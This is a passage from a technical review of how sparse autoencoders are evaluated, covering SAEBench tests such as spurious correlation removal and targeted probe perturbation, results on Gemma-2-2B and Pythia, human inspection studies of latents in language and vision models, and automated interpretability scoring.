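The model then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on four unrelated subjects, including US history and geography. The test counts only questions that the model originally answered correctly under every ordering of the options. It runs 16 combinations of settings, rejects those that lower accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so the result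 covers a single topic.

### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) grew out of an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which trained a classifier on Pythia-70M activations. The training data included only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could tell the groups apart by either profession or gender. It mostly learned gender, which it predicted with 87.4% accuracy on a balanced set with men and women in both professions, compared with 61.9% for profession. The researchers inspected 67 latents that influenced the classifier and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0%, close to chance.

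Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated this. In the version that SAEBench uses, a probe trained to detect gender replaces the human judge, and each latent receives a score:

Attribution = (d · P) × (mean value for one gender − mean value for the other)

Here d is the latent's direction and P the probe's weights. The score is large when the latent is more active for one gender and its direction also moves the probe. The test sets the n latents with the largest scores to zero (n is 20 in the main results) and computes

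SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept − accuracy before)

In the original experiment, a classifier trained on balanced data predicted profession with 93.0% accuracy, so the human judges' choices would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the reviewer's sentiment replaces gender.

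Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works on any dataset with several classes because it does not need a misleading correlation. It uses one probe for each of five professions, including attorney and dentist. For "attorney", the test zeroes the latents that contribute most to that class and measures how far each probe's accuracy drops. If the attorney probe drops by 15 points and the others by 2 on average, the score for that class is 0.13. The TPP score is the average of the class scores.

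SCR and TPP set latents to zero because this is a stricter check than the interventions in RAVEL and unlearning. Changing a few latents by a large amount can change a model's output even when many other latents also encode the concept. Setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the chosen latents encode all of it.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead on sparse probing is doubtful, since Karvonen and colleagues call them only "near best" at it on the project's website. Above an L0 of 200, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared. At an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven kinds on reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, so someone choosing by reconstruction alone would not have picked the kind that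 separated concepts best.

Among the other kinds of SAE, the original ReLU SAE did worst on five tests, but its largest version had the best one-latent probing accuracy of all when L0 was above 200. The kinds designed mainly to improve reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the task tests.

A comparison between ReLU and TopK SAEs can depend on how well each was trained. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than other kinds, but after they switched to a better training recipe, ReLU SAEs showed the most. They suspect that absorption was low in the earlier SAEs because many latents were dead, meaning that they never became active.

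Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every kind of SAE, but they also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most kinds as dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka generally gained. Karvonen and colleagues still found the fall for most kinds when they varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500, so it probably didn't arise just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption caused it. Insufficient training may also contribute, because the largest dictionaries had 16 times as many latents to train on the same data. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP as they grew, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

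No single L0 suited every test. Sparser codes often made latents easier to describe, while denser codes improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Denser codes also improved results on RAVEL and TPP, where scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. Scores on sparse probing and SCR sometimes peaked at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but a researcher interested only in RAVEL, for example, should choose a higher one.

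### A result that did not carry over to a smaller model

On Pythia-160M, reconstruction results followed the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but results for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption looked quite different. Matryoshka, for example, had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent spelling, professions and demographics more weakly. They base their main conclusions on Gemma because it is closer to the models people use.

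Karvonen and colleagues (2024) left the Amazon reviews out of their tests on Pythia-70M because probes on that model were poor at identifying product categories. An SAE can't be expected to isolate a concept that is hard to read from the model's activations.

For professions, the explanation is weaker. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a classifier using activations from Pythia-70M, which is smaller than Pythia-160M, reached 93.0% accuracy at telling professors from nurses. That result does not prove that the model has a robust concept of profession, because probes can pick up on the words in a text. When Karvonen and colleagues probed a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, they got 84% accuracy on the sparse-probing tasks, compared with 94% for the trained model. Still, the information SCR needs was available for at least one pair of professions.

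The test may also have changed between models. In the 2024 experiments, probes trained on the biased biographies relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M and mostly on profession in Gemma-2-2B. Removing latents could improve accuracy only on the concept the probe relied on less. The table gives accuracy on balanced data before removal and after the best removal with any SAE.

| Subject model and professions | Gender, before → after | Profession, before → after |
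|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

For professors and nurses, the best removal gained 19 points on both models, but it removed gender to reveal profession on Pythia and profession to reveal gender on Gemma. An SAE design could be good at one of these tasks and ordinary at the other. One conjecture is that profession occupies many narrow latents and gender only a few, in which case a design that resists splitting would help more on Gemma. The direction also depends on the probe's batch size and learning rate, so Pythia-160M may not behave like Pythia-70M. Running SCR in both directions on both models would show whether a design does better in one direction than the other.

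The number of latents removed raises a similar problem. In the same paper, Karvonen and colleagues had to remove more latents from larger models to see clear differences between SAEs, so removing 20 latents may be a stronger intervention on Pythia than on Gemma.

Size doesn't explain all differences between models either. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BatchTopK SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.147 on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B, though both models have eight billion parameters. Every kind of SAE tested in the paper scored below 0.01 on Qwen. Qwen's activations may suit SAEs better, or Qwen may represent first letters in a way that the test misses, and we can't tell which from the absorption score alone.

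In any test built on concepts that people choose, a low score can mean that the SAE failed to isolate a concept, that the model barely represents it, or that the model represents it in a form the test does not detect. Comparing the scores of SAEs that read the same activations is reasonable for the concepts tested, because the model's contribution is the same for all of them. That contribution varies across models, and the SCR result suggests that even the ranking of methods can change. Matryoshka's lead on SCR is therefore a finding about Gemma-2-2B until someone replicates it on another model. Its lead over BatchTopK on absorption has more support, since Jin and colleagues also found it on Llama-3-8B (0.035 against 0.147).

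Even changing one model can change these scores. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) compares Gemma-2-2B before and after removing half its weights. At one early layer, pruning with Wanda left the normalised KL score almost unchanged (0.9917 before, 0.9915 after), but SCR fell from 0.24 to 0.18 and TPP from 0.025 to 0.017. Explained variance also fell, from 0.87 to 0.84, so the lower SCR and TPP scores could reflect weaker concepts in the pruned model, a worse fit between the SAE and the model's activations, or both.

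Reporting how accurately an unrestricted probe detects each concept in each model would help readers interpret such gaps. It would show which concepts a model barely represents, though not how models differ in representing them. SCR's formula already divides by the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept. This adjusts for a low maximum accuracy, but not for a change in which concept the test removes.

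### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight tests into one number because users want different things from an SAE, the tests differ in scale and noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary.

In results from Jin and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had a normalised KL score of 0.962 and an absorption rate of 0.191, while Matryoshka had 0.960 and 0.036. The absorption gap is about 65 times the KL gap, so how well each SAE preserves the model's predictions would count for almost nothing in a plain average. Rescaling the tests would still require an arbitrary choice about how large a difference on one test equals a given difference on another.

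Counting wins has a milder form of the same problem. A score like "best on five of eight" gives each test equal weight, but four of the tests (absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) reward SAEs that keep related concepts in separate latents. Matryoshka would have looked mediocre in a suite with one such test and four reconstruction tests.

### How papers from 2026 use the suite

Papers on new ways to build and train SAEs use different parts of SAEBench, and some mainly use its collection of SAEs. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU step with a trainable ratio of two polynomials. They started from SAEBench's SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, trained them further, and compared each with its original at the same L0. To test whether extra training alone explained the improvement, they ran a control with the new function held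 fixed, and found that most of the gain over ReLU SAEs came from making it trainable. Their main results cover reconstruction and the model's loss, and they used sparse probing to check that accuracy had not dropped. This is limited evidence that the new latents are more useful, because reconstruction predicted task performance poorly in SAEBench.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) trains its SAEs on 28.7 million tokens. To match that amount of training, it compares them with SAEBench's TopK SAEs after about 30 million tokens, as well as at the end of their training. It includes five sparsity levels for TopK but only one Matryoshka SAE, with an L0 of 40, so Matryoshka, the kind that did best in SAEBench, appears as a single point instead of a curve.

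Other papers run the task tests on their own SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing for Gemma-2-2B. It uses a separate pilot run to fix the sparsity settings. It also gives the mean and spread over five training seeds, so readers can compare the gap between two methods with the variation between training runs of one method.

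Of these papers, Jin and colleagues' uses the widest selection of the benchmark's metrics. Their method, C2R, adds a penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept. On Gemma-2-2B they report loss recovered, automated interpretability, RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, but not sparse probing or unlearning. Over five seeds, C2R cut BatchTopK's absorption from 0.191 to 0.066 while preserving the model's predictions at least as well. Matryoshka had still less absorption, at 0.036, but preserved predictions slightly worse. In their results for Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka again had less absorption than C2R, at 0.035 against 0.041, although they write that C2R had the lowest absorption on both larger models.

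C2R scored 0.105 on SCR, compared with 0.117 for Matryoshka and 0.035 for BatchTopK. TPP ranked the three methods in the same order. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the better-separated latents are useful in practice, but Chanin advises against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

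## How much can people learn by looking at features?

The task tests in SAEBench start from concepts that researchers choose in advance, such as professions and first letters, so they reveal little about the thousands of latents that match none of those concepts. An older approach is to look at the inputs that activate a latent and check whether they have something in common. This can provide strong evidence about a single latent, especially when experiments follow. Ranking methods or models this way is much harder, because the result depends on which latents and examples people see, and on what they can guess without understanding the latent.

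### What an inspector sees

Researchers usually read latents on a dashboard, a page that collects the evidence about one latent. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used dashboards to rate SAEs trained on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Each dashboard showed:

- the 20 passages in which the latent was most active
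- passages sampled at random from its weaker activations
- the output tokens that the latent's direction raises or lowers most, estimated from the model's weights
- the earlier tokens that contributed most to the latent's value.

One latent in a two-layer model responded to a kind of repetition. If a text contains "blackboard" and "black" appears again later, the latent is active on the second "black". Its direction also raises "board" more than any other output token, which fits this reading. Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule for the pattern and compared it with the latent's activations. Strong activations matched the rule closely, but some weak ones did not, so a reader who saw only the top 20 passages would have missed the exceptions.

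The list of output tokens is also incomplete, because it estimates only the latent's direct effect on the output and leaves out whatever later layers do with the latent. This omission matters little in the last layer of a small model but could matter a lot in an early layer of a large one.

### How the choice of examples can mislead

Papers often illustrate a method with a few striking latents, and readers can't tell how typical those are. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can lead researchers to see what they already believe. Sampling latents at random prevents cherry-picking, but researchers can still interpret the sampled latents to fit their beliefs.

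Strong activations are also a tiny share of a latent's activity. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand will be active a million times in a billion tokens, so the top 20 passages are 0.002% of its activity. Synthetic examples can be even less typical. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the best input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

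A narrow set of texts can mislead even a careful reader. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four sources through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of a song, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each pattern is clear, so a reader who saw only one source would have been confident in an explanation that failed on the others.

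Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how often people see such patterns. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were not just imagined. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, which there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. The pattern changes from source to source because each source occupies its own region of the space.

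SAE latents may be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons, since the latents are inactive on most inputs and researchers usually train SAEs on varied text. But a readable set of examples does not rule out the illusion, and readable latents appear even in SAEs whose weights are partly random.

### What the percentages leave out

Many papers summarise the results of inspection as the percentage of latents that raters found interpretable. Kissane and colleagues rated 30 latents per layer and set a fairly high bar, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top passages and throughout the weaker ones. In GPT-2 Small, 60% to 97% of the rated latents passed, depending on the layer.

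In two of those layers the figure was 80%, or 24 of 30. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval of a proportion p from n observations, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.8 and n = 30, this gives 0.77 ± 0.14, or about 63% to 90%. Kissane and colleagues used a more conservative method that gives 61% to 92%. For a layer that scored 70%, they report 51% to 85%, so the sample is too small to tell the two layers apart. A study would need about 290 latents from each dictionary to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70%.

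The percentage of latents that people can interpret also depends on whether dead latents are counted. Like many researchers, Kissane and colleagues left them out, defining them as latents that were never active in 100,000 inputs. Suppose 40% of a dictionary is dead and raters can interpret 80% of the live latents. Then only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the whole dictionary is interpretable. Another dictionary of the same size, with no dead latents and a rating of 70%, would look worse on the usual measure even though it contains about 46% more interpretable latents. Reporting the number of dead latents lets readers work out both percentages.

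Raters also differ in strictness. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers with interpretability experience to sort latents from an SAE for Gemma-2-9B into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 across pairs of researchers. They disagreed mainly about how mixed the examples could be before a latent counted as noisy. This makes it hard to compare percentages from different teams' raters.

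The order in which people see the evidence may matter too. The experts in this study could also read explanations written by language models. One expert read the explanations first, searched the examples for the pattern they described, and later reversed three of his or her own judgments. The other two formed a view from the examples first and reversed none. Three people are too few to establish an effect, but it takes no extra effort to hide the explanation until a rater has settled on an interpretation.

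People can't see some faults when they read latents one at a time. One expert compared a latent for words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with another for the word "state". Each seemed fine alone, but together they looked like a single pattern with "state" arbitrarily left out, much like the absorption of "short" described earlier.

These experts took between half a minute and just over a minute to make each judgment. At one minute each, a person would need 273 hours to read all 16,384 latents, so researchers now give most of this work to language models.

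### A blinded comparison of two kinds of SAE

The Gated SAE paper (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used a careful human comparison to test whether latents from Gated SAEs were as interpretable as those from the original ReLU SAEs. Five raters judged 150 latents from SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from SAEs on Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order and did not know which kind of SAE each came from. They also did not know the layer or the part of the model, except that they rated Gemma's attention SAEs separately because of a technical problem. For each latent, raters wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

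The analysis scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0 and compared latents in pairs. Both latents in a pair came from the same layer and part of the same model, and the same person rated them. A strict rater lowers both methods' scores equally, so pairing cancels out the strictness.

Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The one-sided test gave p = 0.06 overall, 0.15 for Pythia alone and 0.13 for Gemma alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to the others but not definitely better, although the same SAEs had differed clearly in reconstruction at every site. With 342 latents and a sound design, people could rule out that Gated latents were much harder to read, but could not show that they were easier. Newer kinds of SAE have since replaced both, so the study's design is now more useful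 than its result.

The study also found no significant difference between the two subject models (p = 0.84). This comparison is weaker because different groups of raters judged the two models, so pairing could not cancel out differences in how strict the raters were.

### Comparing vision models

Researchers have compared subject models more often in computer vision, where a participant can take in an example at a glance. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trace this work back to Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017. For each unit of an image network (a channel of numbers that plays the role of a neuron), the method compares the places where the unit is active with areas that people have labelled as showing some concept. It ranks networks by how many of their units match a concept closely enough. People label the images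 only once, so the method can cover every unit. But a unit that tracks something outside the labels counts as a failure, and Colin and colleagues argue that matching a label is not the same as making sense to a person.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested people's understanding directly. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images made to activate the unit.

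In this experiment, people did only slightly better on units chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. Cherry-picking may therefore matter less than Leavitt and Morcos feared, though the test was so easy that it left little room for a difference. Borowski and colleagues made it easy on purpose, to find out how well people could do at best, and cautioned that it did not support judgments about other uses, such as comparing networks.

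Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, adapted the test to compare models. They tested nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They picked 84 random units from each model and showed each one to 30 people. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

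They then made the test slightly harder for two of the models. The references stayed the same, but the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The drop in a unit's score had little to do with its original score. People had learned to recognise the inputs that activate a unit most, which told them much less about the rest of its behaviour.

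### A guessing problem in the forced choice

Colin and colleagues found a more basic problem with the test, which is that participants can pick the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. If all the images that activate a unit least show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, participants can infer that the answer is the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure this, they repeated the test on two of Zimmermann and colleagues' models but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, confidence interval 51.3–55.9%). Both intervals exclude 50% and they do not overlap, so the score people can get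 without understanding a unit depends on the model.

In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from their own baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses the ranking. Subtraction is only one way to correct for guessing, though. Another is to ask how much of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score people covered:

- ResNet-50: (83 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 57.5%
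- ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) ÷ (100 − 53.6) = 56.9%

The models are practically tied by this measure, so neither ResNet-50's original three-point lead nor the reversal in favor of ViT-B/32 is solid evidence that one model is easier to interpret than the other.

### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong photograph to rule out. In both, a participant first sees an explanation of one latent, made up of a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, plus heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph.

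In the "where" task, participants click on the spot in a new photograph where the latent should appear. In the "what" task, they write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Descriptions receive two scores. Plausibility is their similarity to small crops from the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

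They applied these tasks to six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use without class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. They trained one TopK SAE on the final layer of each model, with ten latents per dimension and 38 active at a time.

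Random latents from two models may do unrelated jobs, so Colin and colleagues used a shared set of photographs to choose comparable ones:

1. Take one photograph from each of 559 broad classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.
2. Train a simple classifier on each model's activations to recognise ImageNet classes.
3. For each photograph, choose the three latents that contribute most to the classifier's prediction, skipping latents that are active on more than 10% of image patches.

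This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different latents. Testing many latents once or twice was deliberate. In a pilot on 80 neurons, a random 30 with complete data gave a steadier estimate of the model's score than all 80 with three trials each on a single image.

The procedure makes the latents comparable in one respect, since they all help to classify the same photographs. But it may favour ViT-S and ViT-B, because those two models learned to classify labelled images. A foundation model could have many readable latents that this classifier hardly uses.

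### The chance-anchored score

Scoring a click takes some care, because one latent may be active in a small spot and another across half the image. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

- s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m
- s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 70% of the image. If activity is spread evenly around its mean, so that m = 0.5, the click scores 0.7. If a small bright spot pulls the mean up so that m = 0.8, the same click is below average and scores 0.44.

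Random clicking does not always score 0.5, the value Colin and colleagues describe as chance. Random clicks have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average score is 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 for the evenly spread latent and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The baseline therefore still varies between models, by an amount nobody has measured. This bias lowers the scores of models with concentrated latents, which scored highest anyway, so it can't explain their lead.

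Guessing from the photograph alone could matter more. People tend to click on the main object, and the selected latents are the ones that help to recognise it, so someone who ignored the explanation might still do quite well. Colin and colleagues ran their control with uninformative images on the old test but report no such control for the new tasks. Without one, it is unclear how much of each score comes from understanding the latent.

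### Results for six models

The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives each model's results, with the "where" score on a scale of 0 to 100. Chance-level plausibility is about 0.19.

| Model | Where | What: plausibility | What: agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
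| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of about the same size on all three measures of understanding. The size of its lead is less certain, because it depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. ViT-B stayed first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed in the last two places.

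They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how capable a model is, because none of its correlations with performance on three vision benchmarks was significant, but six models are too few to show that. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) was −0.77 (p = 0.07), which would be a strong trade-off if it held up in a larger sample.

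Locality was a better predictor. Models whose latents are active in small, concentrated areas had higher "where" scores (a correlation of 0.91) and more plausible descriptions (0.99). Concentrated activity gives people something specific to point at and name. The scoring may add to the effect, because a small crop captures a concentrated latent better than a diffuse one. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the "where" task.

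People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on the "where" task and on agreement, and second to last on plausibility. The confidence averages span only 0.3 points, so this does not show that DINOv2 is especially misleading, but it does show that confidence is a poor guide to which model people understand. Kissane and colleagues and the Gated SAE study asked raters whether they could explain a latent but never tested the explanations on new inputs, so their percentages may measure confidence more than understanding.

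### How much could the SAEs explain?

If ViT-B had a better SAE, it could have won without having more interpretable features, so Colin and colleagues checked three signs of SAE quality.

Reconstruction quality does not seem to explain the results. The SAEs explained 71–72% of the variance for ViT-S and ViT-B, 73% for CLIP, and between 80% and 90% for the other three models. SigLIP had the best reconstruction but nearly the worst "where" score. This evidence is not conclusive, because a few high-variance directions can inflate the share of variance explained, as they do in language models. Dead latents don't explain the results either, since they made up at most 2.5% of any dictionary.

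The third check was whether the latents were stable across seeds. They trained a second SAE for each model from a different seed and counted a latent as stable if the new dictionary contained a similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.5). Only about half of the latents for CLIP and DINOv3 were stable, compared with 80% for ViT-B and 84% for DINOv2. Using only stable latents changed each model's "where" score by at most 3.3 points, and ViT-S and ViT-B still scored higher than all four foundation models.

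These checks make it unlikely that a badly trained SAE produced the whole gap, but another choice of SAE might still have changed it. Every rating comes from one TopK SAE per model, at one layer and one setting of sparsity and relative dictionary size. Nobody rated the latents of the second set of SAEs, which served only to compare directions. A larger dictionary, for example, might have made some models' latents easier to read. Having people rate several SAEs per model, of different kinds and sizes, would settle this. The 6- to 15-point gap between ViT-B and the foundation models would mean little if two SAEs for the same model differed by ten points, but most of it would be due to the models if they differed by only one or two.

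### What inspection can support

The easiest claim to support is that a feature exists, because one well-tested example is enough. Kissane and colleagues tested their interpretation of the "board" latent against two alternatives. To check whether it detected any repetition, they gave the model random repeated text, and the latent was active only on tokens whose first occurrence was followed by "board". To check whether it was active whenever "board" was likely to come next, they wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails "on a chalk", and the latent stayed inactive. Across a million tokens, they found 68 places where the latent should have been active under their interpretation but was not, and in these places "board" was clearly not the right next word. Leavitt and Morcos call existence a weak kind of hypothesis because finding a selective unit does not show that it matters,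 but the evidence for what this latent detects is strong.

A random sample can give a rough estimate of how common such features are in the whole dictionary, with a wide interval and a denominator that includes dead latents. Once inspection has suggested a precise pattern, counting by program works better. Kissane and colleagues searched the same SAE for latents that do for other words what this one does for "board". They found 586 candidates, about 5% of the live latents. An automatic check confirmed 450 of them, while only three latents in a control group passed. They describe this as a crude proof of concept, but a sample of 30 would have been too small to measure a family that rare.

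To show that one method or model is better, a study needs to test hundreds of latents from each side, with the same raters and blinding. It needs that many because Zimmermann and colleagues found that units within one model differ from one another far more than the models differ on average. Meeting these requirements is feasible when comparing two methods on one model. Comparing two models also requires more than one SAE per model and a separate measurement, for each model, of what people score without useful examples. None of the studies above did all of this, so ViT-B's lead is not yet a firm result, though it is the best available evidence of a difference between models.

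Looking at examples cannot establish what a feature causes. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known neuron that closely tracked the sentiment of a text, but when other researchers switched it off, the network still classified sentiment almost as well. Causal claims need an intervention and a prediction of what it will change. For the "board" latent, the prediction was that switching it off would make the model worse at predicting "board" and little else. When Kissane and colleagues did this across 10 million tokens, 82% of the increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

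## Can a language model judge how interpretable a feature is?

An automated interpretability score measures how well one language model can predict a latent's activity from a description that another model wrote. Papers often use the average score to compare kinds of SAE. Language models agree with people fairly well when both judge the same examples, but a single latent's score can change completely when the examples change.

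### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the procedure:

1. Run the subject model and the SAE over a large body of text and record where each latent is active. They used 10 million tokens.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each, along with the strength of each activation.
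3. Have the explainer write a short description of what the passages share.
4. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, together with new passages. Some of these activate the latent and some do not, and the scorer predicts which are which.
5. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activity.

They put the cost of describing a million latents at $200.

The choice of passages in step 2 affects the description. When the explainer was given only the passages with the strongest activations, it tended to write concise, specific descriptions that failed on weaker ones. Random sampling led to broader descriptions, but they sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Taking passages from each tenth of the activation range could make the description too vague to be useful.

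Step 1 determines which latents can receive a score. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% were active fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000 latents. A study that skips rare latents therefore scores a smaller share of a large dictionary than of a small one.

### Four scores for one latent

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four common ways of scoring a description. One of their examples is a latent from a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M. Gemini Flash, a small Google model that served as both explainer and scorer, described it as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions".

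- Simulation asks the scorer how strongly the latent is active on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. If the real values on "Let x = 4" are 0, 3, 6 and 3, and the scorer predicts 0, 6, 6 and 0, the correlation is 0.71.
- Detection asks whether each passage as a whole fits the description. Van der Ben and colleagues used the 10 passages that activated the latent most and 10 random ones in which it was inactive. With yes-or-no answers, the score is the average of two shares: active passages accepted and inactive passages rejected. Accepting 4 of 10 equations and rejecting 9 of 10 other passages would give 0.65. Guessing gives 0.5.
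- Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks are in the right place. In "Let x = 4 before lunch", marking "x = 4" would be right and marking "lunch" would be wrong. The score again runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing.
- Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on the described concept. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced this version. The scorer rates each passage as showing the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the partial cases drop out. The rest are ranked by activation. At each passage that shows the concept, one takes the share of passages so far that show it, and the score is the average of these shares. If the top three passages are an equation, a recipe and another equation, the score is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

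Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the procedure five times for this latent. Each time, they drew 10 passages at random from the 100 that activated it most.

| Draw | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −0.18 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

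The explainer wrote nearly the same description every time, so the description cannot have caused the scores to change. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the changes to the test passages. Under simulation scoring, the latent looks well understood on the second draw and not understood at all on the fifth.

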